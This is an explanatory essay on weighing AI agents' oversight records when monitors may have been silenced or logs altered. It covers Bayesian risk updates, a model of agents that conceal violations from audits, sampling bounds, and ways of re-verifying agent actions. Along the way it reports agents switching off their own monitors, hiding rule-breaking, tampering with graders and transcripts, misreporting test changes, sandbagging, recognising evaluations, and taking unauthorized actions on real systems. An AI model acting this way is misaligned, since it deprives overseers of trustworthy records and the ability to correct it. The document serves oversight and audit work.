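Now suppose the investigator learns that an intruder may have silenced the monitor, making it report every run as clean. There is a 20% chance that this had happened by the time of the run in question. A bad run then gets a clean verdict with probability 20% + 80% × 10% = 28%, and a good run with probability 20% + 80% × 98% = 98.4%. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these figures with the original 2%:

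(2% × 28%) / (2% × 28% + 98% × 98.4%) = 0.58%

The risk has almost tripled, but it is still about 70% lower than it was before the doubtful verdict. If it were certain that the intruder had silenced the monitor, every run would get a clean verdict and the risk would return to 2%. The record would then prove nothing, but the investigator would be no worse informed than without a monitor.

A safeguard can also fail without an intruder. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content, and retroactively changed its rating of a risk involving chemical and biological weapons.

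### When bad runs silence the monitor

The 20% example assumes that the monitor was equally likely to be silenced in good and bad runs. That is reasonable if the monitor crashed at random or if the intruder wanted only computing power, but it is a poor assumption if the agent could switch off its own monitor, because it would have most reason to do so when misbehaving.

Suppose that silencing is 90% likely for a bad run and 10% likely for a good one.

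| State of the monitor | Chance of a clean verdict for a bad run | Chance of a clean verdict for a good run | Risk after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10% | 98% | 0.21% |
| 20% chance of silencing for any run | 28% | 98.4% | 0.58% |
| 90% chance for bad runs, 10% for good ones | 91% | 98.2% | 1.9% |
| Certainly silenced | 100% | 100% | 2% |

In the third row, the monitor is silent in only 11.6% of all runs, yet its clean verdicts are almost worthless. If the same share of runs had gone silent at random, the risk would be 0.42%. Total downtime is therefore a poor measure of the damage. An investigator should also check whether the outages coincided with anything suspicious, such as large refunds or new administrator accounts.

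### Gans and Holden's model of concealment

Theory gives a reason to expect missing evidence and misconduct to go together. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that can take an authorized or an unauthorized action. If it takes the unauthorized one, it also decides how much to conceal. The company running the agent commits in advance to a random auditing process and writes the penalty for getting caught into the agent's training objective. The agent understands the odds and does whatever it expects to score best on that objective.

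More auditing deters some agents in this model, but gives those that still break the rules more reason to hide it. This can reduce the number of violations an auditor catches. In a small example, an unauthorized action is worth 1 to the agent and the authorized action is worth 0. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time and a concealed one 10% of the time. Concealment reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, and getting caught reduces it by 1, which cancels the gain from the violation.

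| Runs audited | Agent's payoff from an open violation | Agent's payoff from a concealed violation | What the agent does | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.78 | Violates openly | 18% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.76 | Violates and conceals | 4% |

The company has doubled its audits but catches less than a quarter as many violations, even though the agent breaks the rules as often as before. A drop in detected violations after a company tightens oversight is therefore weak evidence that its agents are behaving better.

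A larger penalty can solve this problem. To deter the agent, the following has to hold for every level of concealment open to it:

audit rate × chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain − cost of concealment

With a penalty of 100 instead of 1, auditing 8% of runs is enough, because 8% × 10% × 100 = 0.8, the value of a concealed violation. With a penalty of 1,000, the company needs to audit only 0.8% of runs. An employer could not impose such penalties on a person, who has limited wealth and can refuse the job, but a developer can write any number into an agent's objective. However, no penalty is large enough if the agent can erase all the evidence for less than the violation is worth, because the chance of detection is then zero.

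Rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be worse than losing the task's reward. If an agent can use resources to find out whether it will be audited, audits must stay above some minimum frequency to deter it, however severe the penalty.

Gans and Holden apply these conditions to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for the task, so trying to cheat was never worse for them than stopping. They also expected the grader to be fixed in advance, which made it worth finding out how it worked. But the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed.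 Gans and Holden therefore blame the small penalty and when the grader was chosen, both of which OpenAI controlled. Giving agents some credit for stopping would also have made cheating less attractive.

These results are theoretical predictions, not measured failure rates, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. The main doubt is whether training gives a penalty as much weight in an agent's choices as the developer intended. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action an agent prefers. They add that concealment may require no sacrifice from an agent that uses the company's own computers.

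The calculation in the table's third row needs only the much weaker assumption that agents breaking the rules are more likely than others to tamper with their records. The July 2026 agents give some support for this, since those that explained their tampering wanted to fool a scorer they expected to punish cheating. If an agent could reach its own monitor, an investigator should assume that rule-breaking and tampering are linked unless there is evidence against it.

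### Records that keep their value

A suspect record keeps most of its value as evidence if it harms whoever could have altered it. The entries about false certificates in DigiNotar's logs are one example. Fujitsu's list of known errors was persuasive evidence of faults in Horizon because Fujitsu had reason to protect the system's reputation. An agent that expects punishment for cheating has little reason to add a false confession to its transcript.

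Rein (2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*) observes that recent incidents left significant evidence of misbehavior in the agents' reasoning and logs, and that current AI systems seem relatively bad at hiding it from human reviewers. Rein nevertheless recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical.

The investigator has to know who controlled the record and what they wanted, which is not always obvious. Someone trying to ruin a certificate authority would have a good reason to plant evidence of false certificates. An agent might also admit to a small violation to draw attention away from a larger one.

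A record may be mistaken even when nobody had a reason to forge it. In the example above, about 48% of a working monitor's alarms come from bad runs. If the monitor sometimes goes silent at random, this figure stays the same, because true and false alarms are lost in equal proportion. But if silencing is 90% likely for bad runs and 10% likely for good ones, only about 9% of the surviving alarms come from bad runs. The rest are false alarms about good runs. An old alarm therefore needs some supporting detail, such as the command that triggered it.

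Some results are also hard to fake. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyzes AI agents that can hide their capabilities but cannot fake ones they lack. On that assumption, an old test result in which an agent solved a hard problem is good evidence that it had the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because the agent may have failed on purpose. The assumption does not hold if the agent can cheat on the test. Many of the agents in OpenAI's July test got correct answers by unauthorized means, so those answers did not show that they could exploit the intended flaws.

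### What random checks can establish

An investigator with too many suspect records to re-verify can check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is altered, the chance that *n* checks find no alteration is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is approximately:

3 / *n*

If 100 checks find no alterations, the 95% upper bound on the share of altered records is about 3%. After 300 checks with no alterations, it is about 1%.

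The bound helps detect widespread tampering but gives little assurance about a single important record. One percent of 10,000 records still allows for 100 altered ones, and an intruder hiding one large payment may need to alter only one. A sample of 300 would have just a 3% chance of including that record, and the investigator would need to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance.

The formula also assumes that each check would reveal any alteration. If checks reveal only a fraction *d* of alterations, the bound rises to 3 / (*n* × *d*). Human readers in the *Hearsay* experiment caught 37% of altered transcripts. If equally good readers examined 100 transcripts and found nothing, the bound would be about 8%. If a chemist had added cocaine to a whole bag, accurate retests of that bag would never expose the tampering.

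The selection has to be random, which is a reason not to leave it to an AI agent. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which four AI models had to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. When the requests had no identifiers, the models selected none in 384 attempts. With identifiers, they selected 78 in 2,304 answers, and every selection fitted a simple rule, such as request numbers divisible by 100. A sender who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could avoid review.

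It is better to draw the sample with a random number generator, and only after copying the records to a place the suspect cannot reach. Otherwise somebody could repair the selected records before the check.

A sample from the log cannot include a deleted entry, so an investigator looking for deletions has to start from an outside list, such as the payments on a bank statement, and check whether the log contains each item. The outside investigators at OpenAI did something similar when they traced messages from the agents' board back to transcripts.

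### Choosing records by consequence

If a few records could do most of the harm, it makes sense to check those first. A rough measure of what a check is worth is:

chance the record is false × chance the check reveals it × harm that this would prevent

The company with the refund agent might have 10,000 suspect records of three kinds. The table uses invented figures and assumes that every record has the same 1% chance of being false.

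| Kind of record | Number | Harm if false | Chance a check reveals it | Expected benefit of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of about £50 | 9,700 | £50 | 95% | £0.48 |
| Refund of about £8,000 | 260 | £8,000 | 95% | £76 |
| New administrator account | 40 | £100,000 | 90% | £900 |

If the company has time for 300 checks, it could examine every new administrator account and every large refund. A random sample of the same size would include about one of those accounts and eight of those refunds. The order of the checks hardly depends on the 1% guess, because the possible harms differ so much. If some checks take much longer than others, the company should also divide the benefit of each check by the time it takes.

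An intruder who knows a fixed threshold can stay below it by making hundreds of small refunds. The company could instead treat the refunds, which total about £2.5 million, as a list of individual pounds, draw 300 of them at random and check the refund that each pound belongs to. A £25,000 refund has a 95% chance of being checked, while a £50 refund has a 0.6% chance. If every refund in the sample is genuine, the same formula gives an upper bound on false refunds of 1% of the money, or £25,000, whether the intruder made one large refund or hundreds of small ones. The company must first check the total against its bank statements, because a refund missing from the list cannot be drawn.

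A record showing who had administrator access deserves an early check, even if little money is at stake, because many other conclusions depend on it. Evidence that will soon disappear is also urgent. If an email provider deletes its logs after 30 days, an investigator should ask for a copy at once and decide later how much of it to examine.

### Four ways to re-verify what an agent did

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
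|---|---|---|
| Matching with outside records | Confirming a particular action | Actions that stayed inside the compromised system have no outside record |
| Inspecting lasting effects | Finding changes to code, accounts or files | Some actions leave no effect, and others can be undone |
| Re-reading transcripts with a new monitor | Finding what the old monitor missed | The transcript may be missing, false or uninformative |
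| Re-running the agent | Estimating how often it behaves in a certain way | The new run may differ from the old one |

**Outside records** give the best evidence of a particular event, but they usually cover only actions that reached somebody else's system. Sending an email leaves a record at the mail provider, but reading a confidential file on the company's own server may leave no outside record. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft design from the internet standards body, would have each participant in an agent's work generate its own audit records, and an independent third party could optionally keep a log too. This would give investigators more records to compare, but records from two participants running on the same compromised server would not be independent evidence.

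**Lasting effects** of an agent's actions can contradict its account of them. In one of Zhang's examples, a coding agent updating a set of tests deleted one it could not convert, then said it had converted the tests. Anyone comparing the old and new code would notice the missing test, even without the transcript. But inspection will not reveal that an agent read a file without changing it. It can also be hard to tell who was responsible, since a strange administrator account does not show which agent created it.

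**Re-reading stored transcripts** can cover far more activity than people could check by hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic discovered in August while collecting material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

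Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring, but the scan would have missed any incident whose transcript lacked such signs, and the reviewer was from the same model family as the models under investigation.

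False alarms are a practical problem at this scale. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of 9.2 million harmless transcripts would leave people with 184,000 false alarms to examine. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs but raised about three false alarms for every two real catches. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) conclude from an economic model of regulation that when human reviewers are scarce, the precision of AI screening matters as much as how much it detects.

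Processing capacity can also limit an investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) notes that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher usage limits, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

Adding AI readers helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes grading audits by how independent they are, cites Guneet Kohli's paper *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. A new reader also cannot recover what the transcript leaves out. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors can miss misbehavior if little besides the written reasoning reveals it.

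**Re-running the agent** does not require the old transcript, but AI agents often behave differently when given the same task again. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words) to zero. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that commercial services still do not guarantee identical outputs, because the provider may have updated the model without announcing it or the server may have processed the request alongside different ones. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) also warns that this grouping of requests can change the output.

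How much the results vary depends on the task:

- *EnvPilot* (2026) tested an agent that sets up software environments. In three runs at temperature zero, it succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of the same 112 tasks.
- *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a system that answers questions from long conversations. The number of correct answers varied by at most 13 out of 1,540.
- *ContractBench* (2026) compared repeated runs for 733 combinations of model and task. In 86.6% of them, the result was the same every time. Most of the variation came from a small set of tasks in which timing mattered.

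These figures probably overstate how well an investigator could reproduce an old run. They measure whether an agent succeeded, and two runs can reach the same result by different steps. Totals can also hide changes, because an agent may gain some correct answers and lose others. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that reproducing a failure requires developers to control, replay or at least log the random elements, and that current testing tools offer limited support for this. If nobody recorded those elements at the time, an investigator usually can't recreate the run exactly.

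Re-running a test is more useful for estimating how often an agent misbehaves than for checking the record of an old run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a single new run would show nothing wrong about 79% of the time, and an investigator would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. The investigator would still not know what had happened in a particular old run.

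It may also be impossible or unsafe to restore the original conditions. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests, and a repeat without it would not give the agent the same opportunities. An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it did before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

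To investigate a disputed event, an investigator should normally start with outside records and the event's lasting effects. Re-reading transcripts can show where else to look, and re-running the agent can show whether a suspicion is plausible.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An argument about what a model was capable of can sometimes support a conclusion that the oversight records cannot. Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend, was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely across a model's behavior as a whole, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment.

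Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

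METR's review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted METR's write-up or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the write-up.

Limited capability lowers the risk before anyone considers the monitor's verdict. The earlier calculation started with a 2% risk, which stayed at 2% if the monitor was certain to be silenced. If the models are so limited that the chance of a particular catastrophe is only 0.01%, the risk stays at 0.01% in the same case. The conclusion that the risk is low can therefore hold even if the monitoring records are worthless.

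But this argument covers only harm the models are unable to cause. Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, was capable of the unauthorized actions in the British test. The argument also depends on capability tests, which are themselves oversight records, and a low score is weak evidence if the model could have failed on purpose.

This argument also becomes weaker as models improve. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. A developer has to make the argument again for each more capable model, and the less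 it can rely on limited capability, the more it needs trustworthy monitoring records.
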